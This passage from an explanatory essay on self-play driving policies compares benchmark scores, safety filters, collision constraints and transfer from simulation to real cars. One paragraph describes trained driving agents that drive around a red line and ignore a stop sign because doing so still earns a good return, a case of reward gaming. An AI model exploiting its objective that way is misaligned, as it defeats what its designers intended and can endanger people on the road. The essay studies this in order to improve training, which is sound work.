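| Recorded human traffic | 3.1 / 21.2 | 21.2 / 63.7 | 11.5 / 70.2 |

BehaviorBench also gives each drive an overall score from 0 to 100. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane position. Averaged over three training runs with IDM traffic, the hybrid scored 57.1 in the difficult scenes, the learned policy 45.1 and PDM 24.1. In the random scenes, the hybrid scored 69.1, the learned policy 58.1 and PDM 63.9. The learned policy beat the hybrid only in difficult scenes with cautious traffic, by a narrow margin.

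On nuPlan, the hybrid scored 92.5, barely above PDM's 92.1. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following a lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to score well on that benchmark. This makes Gigaflow's nuPlan score of 93.8 weaker evidence that it can negotiate with other drivers.

The hybrid's checks work somewhat like a safety filter. In the first stage, no amount of comfort can make up for a predicted collision. But the learned policy only takes over when PDM has found no acceptable path, and the policy's proposals may all be bad too. The predictions are also crude, because a stationary car is treated as likely to stay where it is. That assumption failed when Talos drove around Skynet in 2007.

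### What a limit on collisions would change

To tell whether a failure comes from the objective or from poor generalisation, one can put the policy back in its training world and check whether the bad behaviour still earns a good return. Driving around a red line and ignoring a stop sign both do. More practice may only make the agent better at such behaviour, so designers have to change what they reward or penalise. Crashing into IDM traffic, however, loses points under the original reward. The agent crashed because it hadn't learned how those cars behave.

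A limit on average harm during training would do little to prevent such crashes. Suppose the designers of the BehaviorBench policy had allowed at-fault collisions in 1% of the difficult scenes. The policy causes them in only 0.5% when driving among copies of itself, so an algorithm like MAPPO-Lagrangian would lower its multiplier to zero, and the limit would have no effect on training. The same policy would still cause collisions in 4% of scenes with IDM traffic. Designers could instead apply the limit to driving among many kinds of drivers, but they would then have to include those drivers in training, which would also make a collision penalty more effective.

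A car's own objective also gives it only limited protection from a reckless car. With collision weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, about 19% of pairs in the Tartu experiment would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. In those pairs, the other car's weight made little difference. A strict limit on the careful car would have the same problem if that car could not escape.

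These results support better training partners, human data and checks during driving more than they support a limit on average collisions in training. But none of these projects trained the same policy with such a limit for comparison, so one might still have helped.

### From simulated roads to real ones

Gigaflow's agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise, rather than working them out from camera images. Their world contains roads, traffic lights and moving boxes of various sizes, but no police officers directing traffic or school buses with stop arms, both of which led to recalls of Waymo's cars. The researchers accept that they cannot make claims about real driving until they have modelled perception more closely and transferred a policy to a vehicle.

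In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to driving from camera images. They trained one policy by self-play with exact positions, trained a second to copy it from simple rendered images, and then adapted the part of the second policy that interprets images to real camera data. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the resulting policy completed an average of 50.1% of each route, compared with 49.8% for the same type of network trained on human driving. But on the most extreme routes it completed 35.4%, compared with 47.1% for the network trained on human driving. Self-play can therefore compete with human data even when a car has to interpret images, but neither method comes close to Gigaflow's near-perfect driving among copies of itself.

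Sisask et al. consider their policies' collision and off-road rates too high for Tartu's streets. They also want future training to include hidden objects and detection errors, because a real car will not always have the correct position of every object around it.
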